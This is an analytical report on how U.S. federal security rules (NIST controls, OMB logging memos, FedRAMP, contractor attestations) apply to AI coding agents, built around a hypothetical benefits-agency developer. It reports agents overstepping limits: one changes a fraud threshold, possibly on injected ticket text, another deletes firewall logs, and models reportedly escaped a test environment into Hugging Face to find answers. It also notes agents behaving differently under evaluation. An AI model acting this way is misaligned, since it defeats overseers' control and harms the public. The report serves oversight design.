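The definition is less helpful for an agent that runs unattended. If a recipient's complaint starts the agent at night, the recipient triggered the work but has no authority over the code. As with accountability under FISMA, the agency has to decide which individual the agent is acting for. If it never does, the agent is acting for no particular individual, so it is arguably not a user and should have no access.

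People could also disagree about whether the agent was acting on Ortiz's behalf when it changed the threshold. For access control purposes it was, because it used access that the agency had granted for her work. That doesn't settle whether she is to blame, because the definition covers access, not intent.

IA-2, the control on identifying staff, requires an agency to identify each user uniquely and associate that identity with the processes acting for them. Users are employees, contractors and others with similar status, so a coding agent is not one. But the agent is a process acting for a user, so when an employee starts an agent, the agency must be able to trace it to that employee. The agency can let the agent work through the employee's login, or give the agent its own account and record its link to the employee.

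### What the controls require

| Control | What the agency must do | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| AC-2, account management | Decide which types of account to allow; approve, monitor and review accounts; remove those it no longer needs | Low, Moderate, High |
| AC-6, least privilege | Give users and their processes only the access their assigned tasks need | Moderate, High |
| IA-2, identifying staff | Identify each person uniquely and link that identity to processes acting for them | Low, Moderate, High |
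| IA-4, identifiers | Authorize each new identifier, and wait a set period before reusing one | Low, Moderate, High |
| IA-9, identifying services | Uniquely identify and authenticate chosen services and applications before they communicate | None |
| AU-2, event logging | Choose which types of event to log, and give reasons | Low, Moderate, High |
| AU-3, record content | Record what happened, when, where, its source, its outcome and the identities involved | Low, Moderate, High |
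| AU-12, record generation | Make the system produce those records | Low, Moderate, High |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | Provide irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for one, took certain actions | High |

IA-9 and AU-10 would be the most useful controls for identifying an agent. The benefits agency's payment system is rated Moderate, so the agency can skip both and still meet its default controls without giving any agent its own identity.

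AC-2 requires the agency to assign account managers and to choose the people or roles who approve new accounts. This is easy when each agent has one account, but manual approval is impractical when an agent starts sub-agents that need 50 short-lived accounts in an afternoon. The agency could approve a template with fixed permissions and an automatic expiry, and let software create accounts from it. AC-2 does not mention templates, but this seems a reasonable way to meet it.

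AC-2(3), in the Moderate and High baselines, requires the agency to disable accounts that are no longer associated with a user or individual. If Ortiz resigned, the agency would need to find a new sponsor to answer for her agents or disable their accounts. IA-4 restricts the reuse of account names. Without that restriction, an investigator could attribute a retired agent's actions to a new agent with the same name.

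AU-2 leaves the agency to decide whether to log every command the agent runs or only its finished changes. AU-3 requires each record to establish the identity of any individuals, subjects or other entities associated with the event. An assessor might conclude that a record of the threshold change should identify both Ortiz and the agent. Because the agent decides which files to change, the agency would have a weaker case if it argued that the agent is a tool, like a text editor, and that nobody logs which text editor a programmer used.

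For a high-impact system, AU-10 would require irrefutable evidence of the actions the agency selected. Developers can provide much of this evidence by signing their changes with a private cryptographic key. But if the agent can use Ortiz's key, her signature proves only that someone or something with access to the key made the change. It would be safer for the agent to sign with its own key, and for Ortiz to sign approvals with a key the agent cannot use, such as one on a device she has to touch for each signature.

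### One change and three possible log entries

The agent could have submitted its change through Ortiz's login, a service account that several tools share, or its own account. The entries below are invented and simplified.

| Account | Log entry | What an investigator could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ortiz's login | 14:07:12; changed 2 files in payment code; user e.ortiz; from dev-server-3; success | Ortiz, or something using her login, made the change |
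| Shared service account | 14:07:12; changed 2 files in payment code; user svc-build; from dev-server-3; success | One of the tools or people with access to the account made the change |
| Agent's own account | 14:07:12; changed 2 files in payment code; user agent-07, acting for e.ortiz; sponsor e.ortiz; ticket 4821; from dev-server-3; success | The agent's account made the change during a task that Ortiz gave it |

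The first entry leaves what FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* calls an accountability gap. The article is an opinion piece by Duncan Greatwood, whose company sells security products, but his point is sound. A log of an employee's account may not show whether the employee acted, an agent acted for the employee, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. This ambiguity could hurt Ortiz if she did nothing wrong, or protect her if she raised the threshold for a friend and blamed the agent. Other records, such as one showing 40 commands in one minute, might help the investigator, but only if the agency kept them.

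An agency still has reasons to let a coding tool use the employee's login. The arrangement is simple, and the agency can tell its developers that they are responsible for everything done under their names. This works well for a coding assistant, since the developer accepts each suggestion. It is harder to justify when the tool runs commands that the developer never sees.

The shared account is the worst of the three for an investigation. NIST does not ban shared accounts, and its discussion of AC-2 lists them, along with service accounts, as possible account types. IA-2(5) requires people to identify themselves individually before using a shared account, but only the High baseline includes that requirement. At the benefits agency, the investigator would have to check every tool that could use svc-build and every person who knew its password.

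The most useful audit entry names both the coding agent and the user it acts for. One way to produce it is with OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another. In OAuth, a program presents a token, a piece of data that proves what it may do. An extension called token exchange distinguishes impersonation, in which the program is indistinguishable from the user, from delegation, in which the token can identify both. When the agent submits its change with a delegation token, the repository checks the token and can record both names.

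Even this entry does not show why the threshold changed. Ortiz might have asked for the change in her instructions, or the complaint ticket might have contained text that the agent treated as an instruction. To find out, the investigator would need the agent's instructions and the commands it ran. Storing these gives personal data another place to leak from. For systems that handle personal data, AU-3(3), in the privacy baseline, limits which personal details audit records may contain. The benefits agency avoids most of this problem because its agent works only with invented payment records.

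Separate accounts also require changes to monitoring. Microsoft warns that sign-ins by its new agent identities appear in existing logs under labels that current monitoring rules and alerts do not recognize. An agency that gives its agents separate accounts without updating its alerts could log a suspicious sign-in and fail to notice it.

### Giving the agent less access than the developer

Ortiz's login lets her edit the fraud-check settings and approve other developers' changes, but the rounding fix requires neither permission. An agent working through her login may have both anyway, which is hard to reconcile with AC-6 even if Ortiz needs them herself. With its own account, the agent could have permission to read the payment code, edit the calculation and run tests. If the fraud threshold had been in a file the agent could not edit, the repository would have rejected the change.

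These limits are harder to set in advance for an agent than for an ordinary program. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how to establish least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed." To find the rounding bug, the agent might have to read a dozen files that nobody expected it to need. For a development system with no real payment data, a sensible compromise is to let the agent read many files but edit only a few. If it needs to edit another, it can ask Ortiz to extend its access for that task.

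Agencies should also check an agent's permissions while it runs, as well as when it starts. Otherwise, an agent that starts at nine may keep access that its sponsor withdrew at ten.

### The guidance from CISA, NSA and their partners

Most of this appears in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). The Australian government's cyber security centre wrote this guidance with CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2026) announced its release on April 30, 2026, and CISA (2026) followed on May 1. Unlike SP 800-53, the guidance does not bind federal agencies.

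The guidance recommends never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Each agent should be "a distinct principal" with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. Organizations should keep a register of their agents and deny access to any agent not on it. An agent should get credentials for high-impact actions only when it needs them, and it should not be able to change its own privileges.

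One of its scenarios shows why a separate identity is not enough. An organization gives a purchasing agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on, and uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step. A separate account at the benefits agency would have the same weakness if the agency gave it too many permissions.

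ASD's ACSC recommends that policies define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents, and that organizations clearly assign responsibility for errors and harm. It does not specify who should be responsible, which is reasonable because the guidance is for five governments and private companies. The benefits agency could hold Ortiz responsible for the tasks she gives the agent and the system owner responsible for the agent's permissions.

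System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The guidance recommends approval before any high-impact action, such as a system reset or the deletion of critical records, where mistakes can have serious consequences. A person should also review any request to delete logs, and agents should have no write access to the logs. Under the guidance, several agents can approve an action with moderate stakes, but a high-stakes action should have human approval as well as agreement among the agents.

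The hardest advice for a federal agency to follow is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks." Read strictly, this might rule out any work on a program that pays 400,000 people. It is more workable to judge a task's risk by what the agent can do by itself. Proposing a fix in an isolated development system is fairly low-risk if a person has to approve the code before release, but releasing the fix is not. The guidance partly supports this reading, since it recommends starting with restricted access and increasing an agent's autonomy in stages.

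It also describes how long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context hinder accountability by producing huge logs with much repetition. An agent may also act differently when it gets the same prompt twice, so an investigator cannot count on repeating Ortiz's request to see whether the agent changes the threshold again, and the original record may be the only good evidence.

### Measuring how often an agent exceeds its task

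The guidance gives several examples of agents going beyond what people intended. An agent told to maximize a server's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. In another example, a malicious insider asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider has no authority to order this.

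These scenarios are useful for deciding what to block, but they don't include estimates of how often such things happen. Even a published rate might not apply to the benefits agency. ASD's ACSC warns that many security evaluations of agents capture only part of the conditions of real use and can give different results after small changes in wording. Agents may also behave differently when they are being evaluated. An agency therefore has good reason to measure its own agent on its own work.

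During a trial, the benefits agency could have developers list, before the agent starts each ticket, the files and services the task should require. Software would then compare the list with the agent's log and flag anything extra. It should count blocked attempts separately from completed actions, since a blocked attempt shows what the agent would have done with more access. A person would have to read the flagged cases, because some extra edits are reasonable, such as repairing a broken test that was preventing the fix.

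A trial with no out-of-scope changes gives only an estimated upper limit on how often the agent will make them. If the agent completes 300 tasks without one, and those tasks are independent and typical of its future work, the agency can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, because an agent with a 1% rate would have only about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without an out-of-scope change. At 200 changes a week, a rate just under 1% could still mean almost two out-of-scope changes a week. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the agency would need about 3,000 tasks with no out-of-scope changes, all with the same model.

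This kind of measurement also depends on how the agency identifies the agent. If the agent uses Ortiz's login, the software cannot reliably separate the agent's edits from hers.

### OMB's 2026 logging memorandum

On May 22, 2026, OMB replaced the government's logging rules with memorandum M-26-14, Vought's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026). The memorandum applies to systems owned or operated by agencies or by third parties acting for them, but not to national security systems or certain Defense Department and intelligence systems. At the benefits agency, it covers both the development system and the payment system.

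Agencies must collect logs that help them determine "the identity used" for operations, which items someone accessed, changed or destroyed, and which actions changed privilege levels. Recording the identity would help if Ortiz's agent had its own account. If the agent used her login, however, the log would record her identity and could meet this requirement without any sign of an agent. The memorandum discusses how attackers can use AI and how AI can aid monitoring, but sets no rules for identifying AI agents in logs.

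Logs must be searchable for at least six months and retrievable for a year. However, the memorandum's maturity model, which measures agencies' progress, requires six months of searchable logs only at Level 4, the highest level, and agencies only have to reach Level 3. It is safer for agencies to keep logs searchable for the full six months. Even then, the log entry for the changed fraud threshold might be gone if no one noticed the change for 14 months.

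The deadlines depend on when CISA published its technical guide. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) gives the date as August 20, so agencies have until December 18, 2026 to reach Level 1, February 16, 2027 to reach Level 2 and July 6, 2027 to reach Level 3. At Level 1, the required logs have to cover only half of the hardware and software in a system's inventory, so they could leave out the server where the agent runs. The required coverage rises to 80% at Level 2 and 90% at Level 3.

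OMB rescinded its 2021 memorandum as soon as it issued the new one. One analyst questioned how much harm this might do before all the new directives were in place, CyberScoop reports. The concern seems reasonable, but the AU controls applied throughout, so the gap is smaller than it looks. The old rules had not worked especially well. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office documented that more than a dozen agencies had failed to meet their most basic logging requirements, according to FedScoop's *OMB swaps Biden-era cyber memo for new prioritized logging tactic*. OMB concluded that keeping vast amounts of data without a clear use was too expensive and impractical for most agencies. An agency that logged every step of every coding agent could easily run into the same problem.

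### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has been working on agent identity since early 2026 through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems with commercial products. The February concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed a project on applying existing identity standards to agents. In it, NIST asked the public how to handle an agent acting "on behalf of" someone and how to trace its actions back to a human authorization. The paper also proposed tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, which would help an investigator check whether the complaint ticket had misled Ortiz's agent. One of the project's three possible use cases was agents that develop and deploy software.

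Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the comment period ran from February 5 to April 2 and drew more than 600 responses. In August, NIST argued that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of "the user or system operating the agent." The words "or system" allow for an agent that isn't tied to a particular person. That may work technically for an unattended pipeline, but a federal agency that wanted someone to be accountable for the agent would still have to name a human sponsor.

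In September, the NCCoE outlined an effort to demonstrate how to identify, authenticate and authorize agents in a DevSecOps environment, according to FedScoop. DevSecOps combines software development, security and operations, usually in an automated release pipeline, so this is the part of NIST's work closest to the benefits example. The same month, NIST (2026) finalized separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. These matter because anyone who steals an agent's token may be able to act under the agent's name, and the log would then record the thief's actions as the agent's.

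On October 27, NIST published ten principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). As Biometric Update summarizes them, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Humans should intervene when the stakes are higher, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology cannot fully meet every principle.

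The project is still at an early stage. The demonstrations have not yet taken place, and NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* gives its status as "Soliciting Comments". NIST plans to finish with a practice guide in its SP 1800 series, with worked examples that organizations may adopt voluntarily. Until NIST changes the controls themselves, the benefits agency can decide whether to give Ortiz's agent its own account, as long as it can trace the agent to her and limit what the agent can do.

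## Software written by cloud providers and contractors

The benefits agency can decide how closely people supervise Elena Ortiz's coding agent because Ortiz works for the agency. It has far less control over the agents used by its suppliers, who write much of the software it runs. Vought (2026) acknowledges in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* that agencies depend heavily on commercial products and the companies that make them.

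At some of those companies, AI now writes most of the code. Anthropic, whose models power several of the coding tools that agencies can buy, reported in its October 2026 stock market filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the average daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and engineers spend more time directing and reviewing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing does not define a "contribution" or state how much of the code goes into use without human edits. Because Anthropic also sells a coding agent, AI probably writes a larger share of its code than it does at most federal suppliers.

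### What FedRAMP decides and what the agency decides

*Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (Young, 2024), issued as OMB memorandum M-24-15, sets out the current division of responsibilities for cloud services. The director of FedRAMP, which is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), decides whether a service's risk is acceptable for certification. This decision does not replace that of each agency's authorizing official, who may not delegate the acceptance of risk.

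By statute, an agency must presume that FedRAMP's security assessment is adequate for uses at or below the certified impact level. It can overcome the presumption if it has a "demonstrable need" for stricter security or if the assessment package is seriously deficient. Young's example of such a need is a legal requirement that applies to the agency's particular use.

This makes it hard for an agency to object to a certified service just because AI wrote the code. FedRAMP advises agencies not to place extra security requirements on a provider without a demonstrable need, and to notify the program when they add any. If the benefits agency wanted a person to read every change to a certified service, it would have to explain why. A statute that protects recipients' records might be a good enough reason, but general unease about AI probably would not.

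M-24-15 generally excludes from FedRAMP a system that serves only one agency and merely runs on a commercial cloud. If a contractor built the benefits agency's payment system on a rented cloud, FedRAMP would cover the cloud, and the agency's own change controls would still cover the payment system.

### Changing a service without advance approval

FedRAMP used to require providers to ask for government approval before making changes that could affect security. According to MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Director Details New Cybersecurity Service, 20x Expansion*, program director Pete Waterman argued that this "Significant Change Request" process kept commercial companies away and led others to build isolated versions of their products for government. He credits ending the process with attracting several leading technology companies.

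Young encouraged FedRAMP to monitor a provider's process for making changes instead of individual changes, and generally to let providers deploy changes and fixes without advance approval from FedRAMP or an authorizing official. FedRAMP's 2026 guidance for agencies repeats both points. FedRAMP can make exceptions, for example by requiring a provider to submit significant changes for approval as part of a formal plan to correct its failings.

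The detailed rules are in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026). A provider has to evaluate each potentially significant change and put it in one of four categories:

- Routine recurring changes include ordinary patches and the fixes and improvements of a regular development cycle. The provider doesn't send a formal notice.
- Adaptive changes need some planning and usually a few edits to security documents, such as a feature update that took several weeks to build. The provider notifies agencies within 10 business days after finishing.
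- Transformative changes alter the service's risk profile or require major new design work. The provider sends its initial plans at least 30 business days before starting and its final plans at least 10 business days before. It also reports after finishing the change and after verifying it.
- A change of certification class, for example from Class B to Class C, requires a new assessment.

FedRAMP says routine changes are often fully automated and "may occur without human intervention". These changes probably include most of a coding agent's usual work.

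For adaptive and transformative changes, the notice must include the "name and title of approver", the reason for the change and a copy of the impact analysis. A title suggests a person, so this requirement is the closest the notification rules come to requiring human approval. But the approver works for the provider, and none of the required items shows whether that person read the code or whether AI wrote it.

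FedRAMP's rules mention AI as part of a service. Adding a model to an approved AI service is an adaptive change if it does not expose agency data to new services. Adding an AI feature that affects agency data in a new way is a transformative change. FedRAMP gives no example of a provider using AI to build its product. A provider that replaced its human code reviewers with an AI tool might have to treat the switch as transformative, because it arguably alters the service's risk profile. The provider might also consider the switch an internal matter and not report it.

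The provider makes that judgment itself, but it must keep records of how it evaluated its changes and show them to FedRAMP on request. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) states that notification still requires strict change management and does not permit "random change".

For services already certified through the older Rev5 route, these rules have been optional since July 4, 2026 and become mandatory on January 1, 2027, with a grace period until June 1.

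### How FedRAMP 20x checks a service

The older route is expensive and relies on long written descriptions of how a provider meets each control. Waterman told MeriTalk that FedRAMP spent about $1 million, a tenth of its budget, on "a couple" of Rev5 certifications it handled itself. The newer route, 20x, replaces much of the writing with measurable evidence that software can collect. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that 20x was no longer a pilot and that the program would stop taking applications for new Rev5 certifications after June 11, 2027. Will reports that nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, had begun the 20x process by early November.

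20x is organized around short statements of what should be true of a secure service. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists four on changes:

- The provider logs and monitors modifications to the service.
- Where reasonable, it makes changes by redeploying a version-controlled copy, not by editing a running server.
- It automates the testing and validation of changes throughout deployment.
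- It keeps reviewing whether its documented change procedures work.

If a provider's coding agent rewrites part of a login page, the pipeline records and tests the new version, installs it on a few servers, tests it again and then installs it everywhere. If a test fails, the pipeline stops. The logs and test results become evidence for the first three indicators, even though no one has looked at the change. People would normally become involved at the fourth, when someone asks whether the procedure is catching enough mistakes.

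FedRAMP links these indicators to CM-3 and CM-5, the controls on approving changes and restricting who can make them. It also links the indicator on procedures to CM-3(4), the enhancement that requires security and privacy representatives on the body overseeing changes. But the indicators leave out most of those controls' wording, so an authorizing official should not assume that a 20x provider has a change control board just because CM-3(4) is listed.

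Providers must verify the condition of their machine-based systems at least every three days, according to Nextgov's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026). In the pilot, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required validation every three months for anything not machine-based. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) adds annual independent assessments, so people outside the company still examine a provider's evidence. That review may become more automated, since M-24-15 directs FedRAMP to pilot AI in reviewing assessments and monitoring services.

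Automated checks have an advantage over a written plan because each result is evidence about the system on a known date. A plan's claim that the provider tests every change can be out of date by the time an official reads it. But automated checks can only cover what someone thought to measure, so a wrong rounding rule can pass every test.

### The same fix at a provider and at an agency

| Change | Provider of a certified cloud service | Agency running its own Moderate system |
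|---|---|---|
| Small bug fix | Needs no government approval and sends no notice | Analyzes the impact and approves the change beforehand, individually or through a standing approval |
| Larger feature update | Notifies agencies within 10 business days afterward | Takes the same steps, and considers whether the change is significant for the ATO |
| New AI feature that affects agency data in a new way | Sends plans 30 and 10 business days ahead | Takes the same steps; the authorizing official decides whether the system needs a new authorization |
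| Emergency fix | May act first, then notify agencies and complete the assessment | Analyzes the impact first; an on-call official can approve |

The table exaggerates the difference in one respect. A provider certified under Rev5 at the Moderate level also has to meet CM-3, so it has to approve its own changes, but it does not need the government's approval.

Agency approval would become a formality that delayed security patches. A provider with 50 agency customers could not wait for 50 approvals, and an agency official who had never seen the provider's code would have little basis for refusing one.

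That argument is less convincing when a change affects what the service does for the public. Suppose the benefits agency replaced its own payment program with a certified cloud service, and the provider's coding agent changed the service to round only the total payment instead of each part separately. Under FedRAMP's rules, this is probably a routine change because it is minor and part of a normal development cycle. The provider could alter thousands of payments by a cent without telling anyone, even though choosing the rounding rule is the job of the officials who apply the benefits statute.

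FedRAMP assesses security, not the correctness of benefit payments, so it would not have failed here, and the agency would need other protection. The contract could require the provider to notify the agency and get its agreement before changing any calculation rule. FedRAMP discourages extra security requirements, but this term would concern the service's function, so the agency should not need to show a demonstrable need for it. Each night, the agency could also have the service calculate the dozen payments that its benefits specialist worked out by hand, and compare the answers.

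Agencies have to use the security information that providers publish. Under the 2026 rules, providers produce a quarterly report that covers transformative changes, accepted vulnerabilities and incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP's *M-24-15 Section VII. Roles and Responsibilities* requires agencies to give providers feedback on their monitoring material. An authorizing official who dislikes a change can complain, turn off a feature or stop using the service, but usually cannot stop the provider from making it.

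### Speed and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of a restricted environment during a cybersecurity test and got into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Nextgov reports that the models used previously unknown flaws and stolen credentials to reach a production database, apparently to find the test's answers. Hugging Face said the system took thousands of actions over a weekend.

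Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Waterman spoke at a conference for FedRAMP vendors. MeriTalk summarized his message as a warning that companies unable to respond to AI-driven threats at machine speed should not sell to the government. His quoted remark, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace", was aimed more narrowly at companies that say they lack the resources to fix a known, exploitable, internet-exposed flaw within days. He announced no new enforcement.

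On June 10, CISA issued a directive that set new timelines for fixing vulnerabilities in federal systems. In response, FedRAMP (2026) moved its own new vulnerability rules forward by almost six months, to December 7, 2026. Providers that miss that date can keep their certification under a corrective action plan until March 7, 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it.

According to Nextgov, providers are expected to start reducing the risk from the most serious internet-facing flaws within two or four days, depending on the possible impact. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) also requires them to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise.

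Two days is enough time for an engineer to read a patch that an AI tool wrote, discuss it with a colleague and approve it. The rules as written are therefore compatible with prior human approval, if the provider has staff available on weekends. Machine speed, taken literally, would leave no time for that approval. An attacker that takes thousands of actions in a weekend may finish the damaging ones while the approver is asleep, and a provider that takes Waterman's warning seriously will be tempted to let its agents patch live systems by themselves.

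FedRAMP's change rules largely allow this. Routine patches need no human intervention, and in an emergency a provider can make even a transformative change before notifying anyone. Yet the intrusion is also an argument against giving agents that much freedom. The OpenAI models were pursuing an assigned task when they went far outside the environment they were supposed to work in. An agent that can install patches on every server at once could do a lot of harm in the same way.

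A provider can avoid part of this conflict, as the benefits agency could with its login page, by letting software mitigate the flaw and leaving the patch for a person to approve. FedRAMP accepts mitigation that makes a flaw unreachable or harder to exploit, such as a filter that blocks malicious requests before they reach the vulnerable component. Such a filter works best when engineers have tested it in advance, because a bad one can also block legitimate users.

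In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran also responded, introducing the AI Kill Switch Act on the day of Waterman's speech. The bill would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. As MeriTalk describes it, the bill provides for human oversight of those systems. It would not require a company to get a person's approval before an AI system changed its code.

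### The signed attestation and its repeal

FedRAMP does not assess software that agencies install on their own machines. From 2022 until January 2026, OMB required agencies across the government to get a signed statement from the producers of much of this software that they followed secure development practices. Memorandum M-22-18 set the requirement, and M-23-16 revised its deadlines and scope in 2023. The requirement grew out of the government's response to the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in an update to a widely used network management product.

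CISA wrote a standard form for the statement, and the producer's chief executive or an authorized designee had to sign it. The signer attested that the company built its software in secure environments, made a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy, maintained records of where its code and components came from, and checked for vulnerabilities with automated tools or comparable processes. The form did not require a person to read the code, so a company whose AI agents wrote every line could have signed truthfully if it met those conditions. The records of origin might have identified AI-written code, but the form did not require them to.

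M-26-05, Vought's January 2026 memorandum, rescinded both earlier ones. It criticized them for "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and for neglecting insecure hardware. The complaint about paperwork has some merit, since a signature shows little about the quality of a company's code. But with the form, one named person at each company had vouched for its practices, and a false statement could have serious legal consequences.

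Each agency must now judge its suppliers' security. Vought holds the agency head ultimately responsible for the software and hardware allowed on the network, and agencies must keep a complete inventory of both. They can still ask suppliers for CISA's form, and they can require a software bill of materials (a list of the components in a program). For a cloud platform, they should specify that the list covers the live environment. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) advises suppliers to watch for requirements from individual agencies.

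None of these options directly addresses AI-written code. A software bill of materials might show that a payment program uses version 4.2 of an encryption library, but it normally would not show whether a person or an agent wrote the code that calls the library. M-26-05 does not mention AI-written code either, but it leaves agencies free to ask about it. The benefits agency could add its own questions to the form, such as which changes a person reads before release and whether an agent can install code without approval.

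### What NIST asks of code reviewers

M-26-05 points agencies to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, Special Publication 800-218, as a reference. NIST published the current numbered version, 1.1, in 2022. It describes practices for preparing an organization, protecting its code, producing secure software and responding to flaws. CISA drew on these practices for its form.

PW.7, the practice on checking source code in NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, distinguishes code review, in which a person looks directly at the code, from code analysis, in which tools look for problems with or without a person's help. The producer decides whether to use review, analysis or both. NIST's examples include reviews by other programmers and expert reviewers who look for backdoors, but these are not minimum requirements. A producer could therefore follow PW.7 with automated analysis alone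 if it decided that this was enough for the software.

In 2024, NIST added SP 800-218A, a profile for generative AI. It is mostly about developing AI models, and it extends the framework to items such as training data and model weights, the numbers set during training. The profile does not distinguish between code written by people and code written by AI, because NIST assumes that developers should evaluate all source code for vulnerabilities before using it.

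Treating all code alike makes sense for finding ordinary flaws, since a buffer overflow, a common memory error, is just as dangerous whether a person or an AI tool wrote it. It helps less in deciding how much review a supplier needs once AI agents multiply the number of changes. The profile gives an agency no basis for requiring the supplier to add human reviewers as changes increase, so an agency that wants this would have to put it in the contract.

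### Company officials and false assurances

The Defense Department still requires a named person to vouch for a contractor's security. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program, which began appearing in new contracts in November 2025, companies that handle certain government information must meet security requirements. Level 2 has 110 requirements, taken from NIST SP 800-171. After each assessment and again every year, a senior company representative, called the affirming official, must affirm that the company has implemented the requirements and will maintain them.

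The affirming official has a role somewhat like an authorizing official's, but works for the contractor and does not accept risk for the government. The affirmation covers the company's own information systems, not the quality of the software it delivers. The requirements include analyzing the security impact of changes to those systems beforehand, and reviewing and approving the changes, so they would apply if a coding agent modified the server that stores a contractor's defense files. The affirmation could still be true if the same agent wrote faulty code for a defense payroll program.

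A coding tool can also make the affirmation false if a contractor's developer pastes controlled unclassified information into a commercial AI service that does not meet the required FedRAMP Moderate standard or the equivalent. An affirming official who signs without knowing which coding tools the developers use takes a considerable risk, both personally and for the company.

Much of that risk comes from the False Claims Act, which applies to every agency's contractors. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's losses plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Employees who know about a false claim can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery. This matters because an agency will rarely learn on its own that a supplier has stopped reviewing code.

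In July 2025, Illumina, which makes genetic sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle such a case. The Justice Department alleged that the company sold agencies systems with vulnerable software, lacked an adequate product security program, and falsely represented that the software met cybersecurity standards. The government considered the claims false whether or not anyone had exploited the vulnerabilities. The settlement did not determine that Illumina was liable.

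The same theory could apply to AI-written code, but only if the contractor has said something false or misleading. Suppose a contractor's bid for the payment system promised that two engineers would read every change. After winning, it used an AI reviewer instead, didn't tell the benefits agency, and continued to bill it. The case would be strong if the promise mattered to the agency's decision to pay. It would be much weaker if the contract had no terms on who reviews the code. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that leaving out a violation of an important requirement can make a claim misleading, but the contractor must still have violated a requirement.

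### GSA's proposed clause and the disclosure of AI-written code

GSA came closest to a disclosure rule in a draft contract clause of March 6, 2026. According to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), contractors would have had to identify any AI system they used to perform the contract. Read broadly, that would include a coding agent. But GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) directed contracting officers to insert the clause in contracts "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities". The clause might not have applied to a contract for an ordinary payment program, even if AI wrote the whole program.

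Companies objected strongly to the draft, and GSA published a narrower version on June 17. PilieroMazza notes that, with some exemptions, the revised clause applies only to GSA contracts in which a large language model will process government data. The obligations for covered contracts are more detailed than before. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that they would also extend to developers, operators and service providers further down the supply chain. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes several concessions to industry, including protection for trade secrets in the documentation that contractors must provide. The clause was still a proposal when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) analyzed it in July in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing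 AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

The revised clause mainly governs what happens to the government's data. It could apply if a contractor's agent read real payment records while fixing a bug. If the agent worked only with invented records, whether the clause applies might depend on whether the agency's source code counts as government data. Either way, a rule about the data sent to a model does not help an agency identify which lines of the finished program the model wrote.

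The requirements described here generally do not oblige suppliers to disclose AI-written code. FedRAMP's change notices have no field for it, the attestation form had no question about it, and neither NIST's framework nor the CMMC affirmation requires it. An agency can ask for disclosure in its contracts, and a contractor that gave a false answer could be liable under the False Claims Act.

A general label for software that contains AI-written code would be of limited use. If suppliers come to use AI to write code as Anthropic does, nearly every product would carry the label, and it would not distinguish a company whose engineers check each change from one whose AI agents release code without human oversight. For the payment system, the benefits agency would learn more by asking the contractor to name the person who approves changes to the calculation, and then asking that person to explain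 the most recent change.

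## Federal AI rules that require human oversight

The rules on authorization, change control and logging apply to federal software no matter who or what writes it. When an agency uses AI itself, it must also follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which OMB issued as memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum requires testing, human oversight and a signed acceptance of risk for uses of AI that OMB calls high-impact. It does not discuss AI-written code, so agencies must decide for themselves whether a coding agent's output can count as high-impact.

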